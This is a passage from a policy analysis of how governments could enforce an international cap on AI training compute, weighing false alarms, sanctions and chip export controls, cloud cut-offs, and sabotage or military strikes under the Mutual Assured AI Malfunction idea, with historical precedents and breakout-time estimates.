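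Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI risks, three days after Washington issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

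Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in Lima that a human should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, proposes building on the Lima understanding by adding a working-level channel for incidents in AI-assisted command systems, with one empowered official on each side.

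An incident channel would be of limited use in a breakout because it depends on a government wanting to report something that a violator would want to hide. The other side could use the channel to raise a challenge privately, and officials who already knew each other might settle an innocent anomaly within hours. But slow communication did not delay the decisions on Russia's missile or North Korea's plutonium, since both governments received the accusations and rejected them.

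### False alarms

A wrong accusation can do a lot of harm and take months to disprove. In August 1998, news broke that American intelligence suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The suspicion put the Agreed Framework at risk, and North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. American inspectors entered nine months later, in May 1999, and found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor or a plutonium plant.

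Such mistakes could be routine under a compute cap. Testing some 500 large data centres every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about 25 false alarms a month. Suppose one site is training a forbidden model and the test catches 90% of violations. A single alarm would then have about a 3.5% chance of being real. That chance would rise to 39% if the flagged site failed a second, independent test of the same quality, and to 92% if it failed a third.

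Confirmation therefore requires several kinds of evidence, and the calculation works only if their errors have different causes. A faulty power meter, for example, could cause errors in two methods that rely on it.

How sure a government has to be depends on what it intends to do. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the damage from an unanswered breakout and C the cost of acting against an innocent party, acting is worthwhile when

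p × L > (1 − p) × C

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If that cost is spread over five years of use, two weeks of idleness would waste about $24 million. At a 3.5% chance of a real violation, a temporary shutdown is justified if it would prevent more than about $670 million of damage. Lost business could multiply both sums several times, but the threshold would still be low for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Under the same rule, a military strike would require far stronger evidence, because C would include deaths and possibly a war.

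Accusations also carry political risks. Each unfounded accusation makes the next less credible, as the Yellow Rain affair did, and inspections requested in bad faith could expose a rival's commercial or military secrets. An agreement could discourage both by requiring an accuser to show its evidence to a technical panel first, though this would add days to the process.

### Responses agreed in advance

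Governments could shorten decision time by choosing their response before anyone breaks the rules. The United States tried this with a 1994 law that required broad sanctions against any country not recognized as a nuclear power that tested a nuclear bomb. India tested on 11 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. But other governments mostly declined to join, and American farmers were losing sales. Congress exempted food exports in July and by October had let the president waive most of the other sanctions.

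Even when a penalty is automatic, officials can use their judgement in making the finding that triggers it, as an earlier American law shows. From 1985, Pakistan could receive American aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and despite mounting intelligence about Pakistan's programme, presidents kept certifying until 1990, after those forces had left. Snapback similarly had no effect until a government chose to start it.

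Imposing penalties automatically after a single alarm would be reckless, because many alarms would be false. Automatic penalties would also give inspectors a reason to avoid firm conclusions, and show a violator exactly how far it could go without being penalized. These objections are much weaker for steps that do little harm and can be reversed, such as an immediate inspection or a temporary shutdown. Governments could make those steps automatic even for doubtful alarms.

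Heavier measures could depend on events that need little interpretation. If a government expels inspectors, refuses access past the deadline or cannot produce 50,000 registered chips, other states can respond without knowing what it is training. People would still have to weigh the evidence in disputes about the purpose of a computing job, and an agreement could give them a deadline while the chips stay switched off.

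## Sanctions and cutting off chip supplies

Governments can order sanctions within days, but sanctions usually take months to hurt the target and may never change its policy. In the hypothetical case from the first section, governments had four months left after their debate. An embargo can cut off most of a country's trade in that time, but it would probably not stop a training run on chips the country already has.

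### Iraq in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, the UN Security Council imposed a trade and financial embargo through Resolution 661, and Resolution 665 then let navies enforce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sanctions Against Iraq*. This was exceptionally fast. Clawson notes in *How Has Saddam Hussein Survived?* that the Council had imposed sanctions only twice in its first 45 years, on Rhodesia and South Africa.

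William Webster, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee on 5 December that after four months the embargo had stopped more than 90% of Iraq's imports and exports. He said it was costing the Iraqi government about $1.5 billion a month in foreign exchange, and that many factories that relied on imported parts had closed. CASI (2000), a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, published the transcript.

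Yet Webster saw no sign that Saddam Hussein was reconsidering. The embargo affected the army "only at the margins", because the troops had large stocks of supplies and were mostly sitting still. Webster thought Iraq's forces could stay near their current readiness for up to nine months. In January he wrote that the main front-line defences were unlikely to weaken substantially in the next six to 12 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Embargo Debated* (1991).

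The economist Gary Hufbauer and his team had studied 115 earlier embargoes and found none that strangled an economy as effectively as the one on Iraq. They thought it might eventually halve Iraq's economy. Embargoes that achieved their aims had cost the target's economy only 2 to 3% on average, perhaps because they demanded less. Nobody learned whether a year of pressure would have worked on Iraq, because the United States and its allies began bombing on 17 January 1991.

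### Russia from 2022

The United States announced its first measures on 24 and 25 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. It sanctioned Russia's two largest banks and restricted exports to the Russian defence, aerospace and maritime sectors. The United States and its allies also froze about $280 billion of Russian reserves.

*Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, estimates that Russia's economic growth in 2022 was about six percentage points lower than it would have been without the invasion and the sanctions. It finds no statistically significant difference in 2023 and 2024. The method cannot separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war itself, and military spending raised Russia's measured output.

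The technology controls are a closer precedent for cutting off chips. The EU's supply of sanctioned goods to Russia almost stopped within a few months in 2022, according to a customs study summarised by Re: Russia. GAO found that world exports to Russia in 50 categories of goods that Russia wanted for its war effort fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022. They recovered to $8.2 billion in 2023, a third below the level before the invasion.

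Russia quickly found new routes for importing electronics. *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (The Moscow Times, 2022) reports a Reuters finding that at least $2.6 billion of computer parts and other electronics reached Russia between April and October 2022. Hong Kong doubled its chip exports to Russia that year to around $400 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

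Trade records conflict on whether Russia's imports of the most critical chips fell. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares exporting countries' records with Russia's. Exporting countries reported that sales in 2022 and 2023 were a third to a half of their earlier level, but Russian customs recorded imports rising from $50–150 million a month before the war to nearly $300 million in December 2023.

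Sellers had reason to hide their exports, so the Russian records may be more accurate. But the weight of these imports fell slightly while their value rose, and GAO reports that Russia was paying more than twice as much for microelectronics as before. Russia may therefore have received almost as many chips as before.

| | Iraq | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 4 days after the invasion | within 2 days |
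| Effect within months | over 90% of trade stopped | EU supply of sanctioned goods almost stopped |
| Later effect | little expected on front-line forces for another 6 to 12 months | high-priority imports a third lower in 2023, growth no longer measurably lower |
| Change of policy | none before the bombing | still at war three and a half years later |

### A run on chips in hand

Iraq's army could hold out because it had supplies in stock. A training run needs even less from abroad, because the government already has the chips and can usually supply the electricity and staff itself.

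Chips fail, and a country under embargo could not easily replace them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects chip stocks outside its proposed agreement to shrink through wear and obsolescence, but gives no failure rate. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 10% a year. For the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it compares a violator losing chips at that rate with one whose stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the world. The second violator adds new chips to the run as they arrive.

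| H100s at the start | Stock keeps growing | Supplies stop on the first day | Supplies stop and a tenth of the chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 28 days | 29 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 123 days | 145 days | 148 days |
| 10,000 | 20 months | 4 years | 5.1 years |

The figures support the common view that supply cut-offs slow a build-up lasting years but do little against a run already under way. A cut-off adds one day for a violator with 500,000 chips and more than doubles the time for one with 10,000.

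But even against a slow build-up, governments would have to cut off chip supplies early, while the project is still small and hardest to detect. If they wait a year, the small violator already has 26,000 chips, and the cut-off delays it by three months instead of 28.

### Measure by measure

Halting chip exports is the simplest measure. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the processors and memory. The United States and a few allies could therefore stop most legal shipments within days, but this would not affect the chips a violator already has.

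Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to work, because they limit how many chips a country can make in future. Since 2019 the Netherlands has not let ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, sell them to China. Chinese companies instead use an older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV). By one estimate they have at least 340 of these, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

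The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban most of the remaining sales and stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. The Hindustan Times later gave the period as eight months. Either period is longer than the example run on 100,000 chips, so the run would finish before the machines lost a day of maintenance. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long the machines would run without service. Critics expect Chinese engineers to take them apart, modify them and copy them.

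Cutting off foreign cloud computing, by contrast, affects chips that the violator is using now. The operator of a Malaysian data centre, for example, can end a training run within minutes if someone has identified the customer and either the operator or its government cooperates. The violator might already have copied out the partly trained model, but it would need other chips to continue training. Cutting cloud access does not affect the violator's domestic chips. A country that rented a quarter of its computing power abroad and lost it would need a third longer to do the same work.

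The United States began to restrict rented access to AI chips on 16 November 2026. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that earlier controls covered shipments of chips but not rented computing. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for the example run, 750 H100s would take 53 years to complete that run, but only 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

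Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Those that don't risk losing future chips, so the rule pressures operators but doesn't directly switch anything off. In a breakout, 90 days would be far too long, and governments would need the power to order an immediate cut-off.

Financial sanctions are the quickest to order. The United States and the EU can block banks and freeze reserves on the day they decide to, which makes it harder to pay for smuggled chips or rented computing. But sanctions don't stop a government from paying its own engineers and power stations in its own currency. A government can also prepare for sanctions, as Russia did by reducing its dollar holdings and developing other payment channels with China.

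A general trade embargo puts pressure on a country's whole economy in the hope that its government will give way. The Security Council could not order one against the United States or China, because either would veto an embargo on itself. A procedure like the snapback of 2025 might formally remove the veto, but other states would still have to stop trading with one of the world's two largest economies.

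The effect times below are estimates based on the two precedents and the run-time calculations.

| Measure | Who controls it | Effect time | Effect on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip exports | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | months to years | none, except that broken chips are harder to replace |
| Stopping sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | years | none |
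| Cutting off foreign cloud computing | host countries, and the United States through chip licences | minutes to months | stops use of chips abroad, none at home |
| Financial sanctions | United States, EU and allies | months | none directly |
| Trade embargo | Security Council or a large coalition | many months, if it works | none, except through spare parts |

### How far controls have slowed Chinese AI

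American chip controls on China are the longest test of a supply cut-off against a large AI industry. The United States imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By then China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip.

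The controls have probably kept China's stock of chips well below what its companies would have bought. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power, including smuggled chips. When Chinese factories make advanced chips with older machines, only about 40% of the chips on each silicon wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks these factories cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

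Chinese companies found other sources, though. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. He did not say that all four companies had smuggled the chips rather than rented them.

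The controls seem to have affected Chinese models less than the number of chips China has. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that if the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Nobody can observe how strong Chinese AI would have been without the controls, and it might have been level with American AI or ahead of it. But after more than three years of restrictions, China still had enough chips to complete the example run in a week if it could pool them.

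These controls were weaker than sanctions against a treaty violator might be, because the US government changed them several times and China did not help to enforce them. A coalition could do better by tracking every new chip and closing the cloud loophole from the start. That would limit the next cluster the violator builds but would not affect the one it already has.

Controls also encourage the target to replace foreign suppliers. Bernstein estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Each round of controls may therefore leave fewer foreign supplies for later rounds to cut off.

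### China's counter-controls

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

China's stronger leverage came from rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. It produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and extended its rules to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States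 does with chips.

Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan later that month, and China paused the October controls for a year. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now lasts until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for magnets in electric vehicles and missiles.

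The truce also covered tariffs and soybeans, and China imposed its April rare-earth controls in response to tariffs rather than chip controls, so the episode doesn't isolate the consequences of restricting chips. It does show that China could hurt the United States enough to bring an American president to a bargain within weeks, while the American controls had been pressuring China for three years.

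Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026 despite the threat. The next day, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Cutting off supplies would also hurt allies. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the Dutch government wants the MATCH Act withdrawn. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties, so ASML could have to break either American or Chinese law.

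A government that feared for its survival would accept such losses, but if it only suspected a violation, it would hesitate, and its companies and allies would press it to wait for better evidence. The cost of sanctions therefore also lengthens decision time.

### Small states and large ones

A small state has the least protection from a cut-off. It imports its chips and machines, probably depends on foreign banks, and has nothing like rare earths to retaliate with. If the United States and China acted together, it would have few other suppliers. With 10,000 chips and no way to get more, the example run would take it years. But a small state that hosts a very large foreign-owned data centre could get the chips it needs by seizing the centre.

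China makes some of its own chips and can retaliate. Sanctions might limit how large its AI industry becomes, but they could not stop a breakout using chips it already has.

The United States would be even harder to sanction. It has far more chips than China, and its companies design most of the world's supply. Taiwan could stop making processors for it, and the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, South Korea memory, and China rare earths. These measures would slow the construction of new data centres but not the use of existing ones. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally in NATO, so all three might be unwilling to try.

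### Whether the threat deters

Sanctions that come too late to stop a training run can still punish the government responsible, and the threat of them may deter it. Whether it does depends largely on what the government expects to gain. Years of lost trade would outweigh the benefit of a somewhat better model for its companies. But if the government expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, it may assume that nobody will be able to keep sanctions in place once it has won.

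Western governments' threat of severe sanctions did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and may have helped it prepare. Its imports of critical chips peaked at more than $160 million in December 2021, which Kossek and Stewart read as a possible sign of stockpiling. A government planning to break a compute cap would have the same reason to buy chips early. A limit on total chip holdings would make such stockpiling itself a violation, which could warn other states before any training began.

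Threats may work better on the companies a violator needs. A data-centre operator that risks losing all future Nvidia chips has a strong reason to check its customers, whatever the customers' governments intend. In Russia's case, new trading companies kept replacing those the United States sanctioned, but a large data centre is much harder to replace.

The MIRI team also proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. If a member's hospitals or companies came to rely on that access, the coalition could threaten to cut it off in a day, without needing months of economic pressure. This threat would matter most to poorer states with few chips of their own, and least to the United States and China, which would own most of the clusters.

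## Sabotage and military strikes

Force works faster than any other response to a breakout. Crisis Group thought the United States could begin air strikes on Iran within days. A strike could stop a training run that would finish before an embargo had any effect, if the attacker knew where the chips were. But attacks tend to delay a programme rather than end it, and an attack on a nuclear power could start a far worse war. Governments with little warning time are also under pressure to strike before their evidence is clear.

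### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for threatening force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it finished. If every government expected this, none would dare to start. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

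The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project early rather than to retaliate afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and continues through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. Escalating in steps gives the other government chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder step was enough. But each step takes time to carry out and assess, so a ladder suits a breakout that takes a year much better than one that takes a month.

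Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, explains why such threats could work today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer would need a long time to protect itself against all this, and would fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

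*Superintelligence Strategy* also dismisses a moratorium without force behind it as ineffective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 TIME article, where he called for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

### Where the red line would be

The main trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. It also argues that no clear step marks the start of a recursion. A model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, and even its developers cannot predict by how much.

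In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and easy to see coming. An AI developer can advance by small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Foreign governments would also have to judge this progress from a distance, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than MAIM's advocates admit.

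Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through those inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even without a precise line for what would trigger retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Governments could make their lines more precise in talks, and a small, early act of sabotage would also show the other side that it had gone too far.

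They also reject the claim that a recursion might take only days or weeks, saying that most projections give months to years. That would be long enough to act only if governments noticed the recursion early. In Gan's model, the second half of the progress from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists takes about three months. A government that became sure of the recursion at the halfway point and then debated for three months would have no time left.

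### What an attack can reach

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would stop a determined state. It could hide or bury its data centres, spread training over many sites, rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

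A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article defending MAIM replies that all large AI projects are still centralised enough for states to cripple them. States that valued this stability could agree to keep their computing power concentrated and unprotected, but a state preparing a secret breakout would have a strong reason to break the agreement first.

The delay depends on how many chips survive. If a share s of them remains and can keep working on the same model, then

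extra time = time left in the run × (1/s − 1)

The table assumes that an attack comes halfway through the example run, that the violator has a recent copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, and that it cannot replace the lost chips.

| H100s before the attack | Half survive | A fifth survive | A tenth survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 weeks | 2 months | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 2.4 months | 10 months | 21 months |
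| 10,000 | 2 years | 8 years | 18 years |

Destroying half of the largest violator's chips delays it by less time than governments might need to debate another attack. An attack on a small project gains years, but small projects are the hardest to find.

Sabotaging the training itself would probably gain less, because developers watch a model's performance closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI reports that players in two war games about AI often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects. This slowed both sides but never halted AI development in the sessions the report's author had seen, which the author acknowledges are a small sample.

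Once training is complete, destroying the data centre does not destroy a model that somebody has copied. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could probably steal the weights of an American model, so the United States would not have the sole control that makes MAIM seem necessary. The comment in MAIM's defence counts such theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense if the danger is domination by one state, but theft makes things worse if the danger is losing control of the model, because two governments could then make the fatal mistake.

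### Whether anyone would believe the threat

In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that a state gains little by giving in to MAIM, because stopping its AI programme would lose it much the same thing as carrying on and being attacked. This is Iklé's argument about restoring the military balance, applied to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a racing state to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. A state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures.

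MIRI worries that if sabotage only delays a project, a state expecting to win permanent dominance may accept the delay. To deter that state, others would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and such threats are more likely to end in war.

Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons could deter sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as proof that vague threats work, but if it deters attacks on American infrastructure, it presumably also deters attacks on American AI.

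These objections apply most strongly to a conflict between the United States and China. A smaller state without nuclear weapons could not threaten comparable retaliation, and it would have few ways to protect a large data centre if the two powers acted together against it.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its effort to build a nuclear weapon and kept it hidden until 1991. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria is not known to have replaced it. Both strikes destroyed their targets, but the results differed because of what the two governments did next.

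Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have, according to MIRI. A violator that lost 11% of its chips on the first day would need 33 days instead of 29 to finish the example run if it started with 500,000 H100s, and 163 days instead of 145 if it started with 100,000.

There is no agreed figure for how long any of these attacks delayed the programme it targeted, because nobody knows how fast the programmes would have advanced otherwise. The bombing of Osirak may have barely delayed Iraq's programme, or even sped it up, if it made the country's leaders more determined. American intelligence estimates imply that the June 2025 strikes on Iran caused a delay of roughly six months.

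### Data centres hit in 2026

Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks of 2026 gives some evidence of how long a damaged data centre stays out of service. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. In April, Amazon lost a second group of facilities in Bahrain, which took its whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

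At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In mid-September it still could not restore access in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and it said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027 (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) mentioned no recovery by late October, more than seven months after the first strikes.

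Seven months is longer than the example run takes on 100,000 H100s. But Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) notes that most of Amazon's customers in both countries had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent. Only data stored solely at the damaged sites was permanently lost. A violator with spare chips in another city could resume training from its last saved copy. Without spare chips, it might still repair its data centre faster than Amazon, because Amazon had other regions to offer its customers and faced the risk of further attacks.

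A delay also gains less in AI than in enrichment, because training methods can keep improving while the damaged site is out of use. If methods become three times as efficient each year, training a model to the same capability would take about 40% fewer operations after six months.

The strikes have already encouraged owners to protect or hide their computers. The Emirates are considering splitting up a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which could power about five million H100-equivalents, and putting some of it underground. An Oracle executive said his company was reluctant to disclose the locations of all its new Gulf data centres, to keep attackers from finding them (The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)). If other companies do the same, an unannounced cluster will look less suspicious, and inspectors will find it harder to tell whether its owner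 is hiding a violation or guarding against attack.

### How the length of the window affects the urge to strike

A government with a long warning time can investigate, negotiate and try milder measures, but one with little warning may have to choose between striking on weak evidence and not striking at all. Extending the rule from the section on confirming a violation shows how much this matters. In that rule, p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the damage from an unanswered breakout, and C is the damage from acting against an innocent party.

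Suppose a government can either strike now or first carry out a check that would settle the question. Let q be the chance that a real breakout would finish before the check does. Striking now risks a loss of (1 − p) × C, and waiting risks a loss of p × q × L. Striking now is therefore better only when

p > C / (C + q × L)

If the breakout has no chance of finishing during the check, q is zero and the government should always check first. If it is certain to finish during the check, q is 1 and the rule is the same as before.

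The table assumes that an unanswered breakout would be ten times as bad as a mistaken strike. It also assumes that the government doesn't know how far the project has got, so every stage is equally likely. The 31-day check is based on the illustrative deadlines given earlier, and the 90-day check is about as long as the debate in the invented case from the first section.

| Breakout time | Chance of a real breakout that justifies striking at once, with a 31-day check | The same, with a 90-day check |
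|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 9% | 9% |
| 145 days | 32% | 14% |
| 4 years | 82% | 62% |

In the earlier example of false alarms, a site that failed two independent tests had a 39% chance of hiding a real violation. Given that evidence, this government would strike at once if breakout took 29 or 145 days, and would be wrong more often than right. If breakout took four years, it would keep checking. Faster checks also help, but only if breakout takes longer than the check.

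The calculation assumes that a strike would succeed and that the only risk is hitting an innocent state. But even a justified strike could start a war. If W is the damage from that war, L − W replaces L in the formula. Striking is therefore never worthwhile if the war would be worse than the breakout. That may well be true between nuclear powers if only a military advantage is at stake.

A longer window alone would do little to restrain a government that shares MIRI's fear of extinction. If it thought an unanswered breakout was a thousand times as bad as a mistaken strike, it would strike on a 4.5% chance that a breakout was under way, even if the breakout would take four years and checking would take 31 days. It would consider the 2% chance that the project would finish during the check too great a risk.

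At a declared site, a temporary shutdown during the check would remove this pressure without lengthening the window, because it makes q zero.

Expecting a strike can also hasten a breakout. Suppose a violator believes it has a 10% chance of being attacked in any month. A 145-day run then has about a 60% chance of finishing, and a 29-day run about 90%. The violator therefore has reason to seize every chip it can and finish quickly, which shortens the window and gives its rival more reason to strike early. Even a government that has kept to the agreement might start a breakout if it expects to lose its data centres anyway.

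### A cap compared with an open race

Hendrycks and Khoja believe the pressure to strike comes from the race for superintelligence rather than from MAIM. In an uncontrolled race, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections backed by a threat of force would let states draw earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

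MIRI reaches a similar conclusion in its criticism of MAIM. It suggests putting the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor long before anyone automates AI research. This would delay some of AI's benefits. A compute cap sets roughly this kind of red line, and it would answer much of the complaint that nobody knows what would trigger an attack.

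In a forum discussion of Plan A, one participant argued that dismantling the chip supply chain would make the threat of strikes more credible and strikes themselves less necessary. By destroying their own chipmaking machines, the great powers would convince everyone that they were serious. The participant put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and thought that the powers would then very likely bomb it. The participant concluded that neither the United States nor China would start such a project, because both would know this. Another participant disagreed, because each country could still gain power by building a somewhat stronger AI than the other.

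Mazarr thinks threats and enforced limits are themselves the danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would make an attack seem necessary. He believes a standing threat to attack over ambiguous conditions would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their own systems harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to restricting the pace of progress.

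A cap would create a threshold, and a government that crossed it would cause an emergency even if its next model was only slightly better. Mazarr finds the absence of such a threshold reassuring. His remedy, hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, also conflicts with a cap, which requires states to declare that infrastructure and usually to concentrate it. A government could use the inspectors' register of chip locations to destroy its rival's declared data centres, then begin its own breakout with little competition. A promise not to attack declared sites while inspectors have access to them would reduce this risk, and would fit both Mazarr's approach and a cap.

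On balance, a cap probably makes strikes less likely than an open race does, as long as a breakout takes much longer than checking an alarm. Mazarr's alternative depends on progress staying gradual. If progress suddenly sped up, racing governments would have no agreed line and no inspectors to tell them how close the other side was.

The advantage fades as the window shrinks. In Gan's main example, a secret project that starts two years into the pause catches up in under six months. Both governments can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike before it is too late, and the concentrated chips make good targets. A cap that leaves large chip stocks in place and never lowers its limits could therefore become more dangerous than it was at the start.

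Governments would not know exactly when they had reached that point. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists the scale of computing needed for key capabilities among the uncertainties that could influence races and preemption. Guesses about that scale imply that the run would take anywhere from two weeks to three decades on 100,000 H100s, and a frightened government would plan for the shortest estimate.

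## Resuming one's own AI development

A state that has kept to a compute cap can respond to a breakout by resuming its own AI development. It can do this without allies, a Security Council vote, or knowledge of where the violator's chips are. But resuming doesn't stop the violator's project. At best, it offsets the breakout by keeping the state ahead of the violator or letting it finish soon after.

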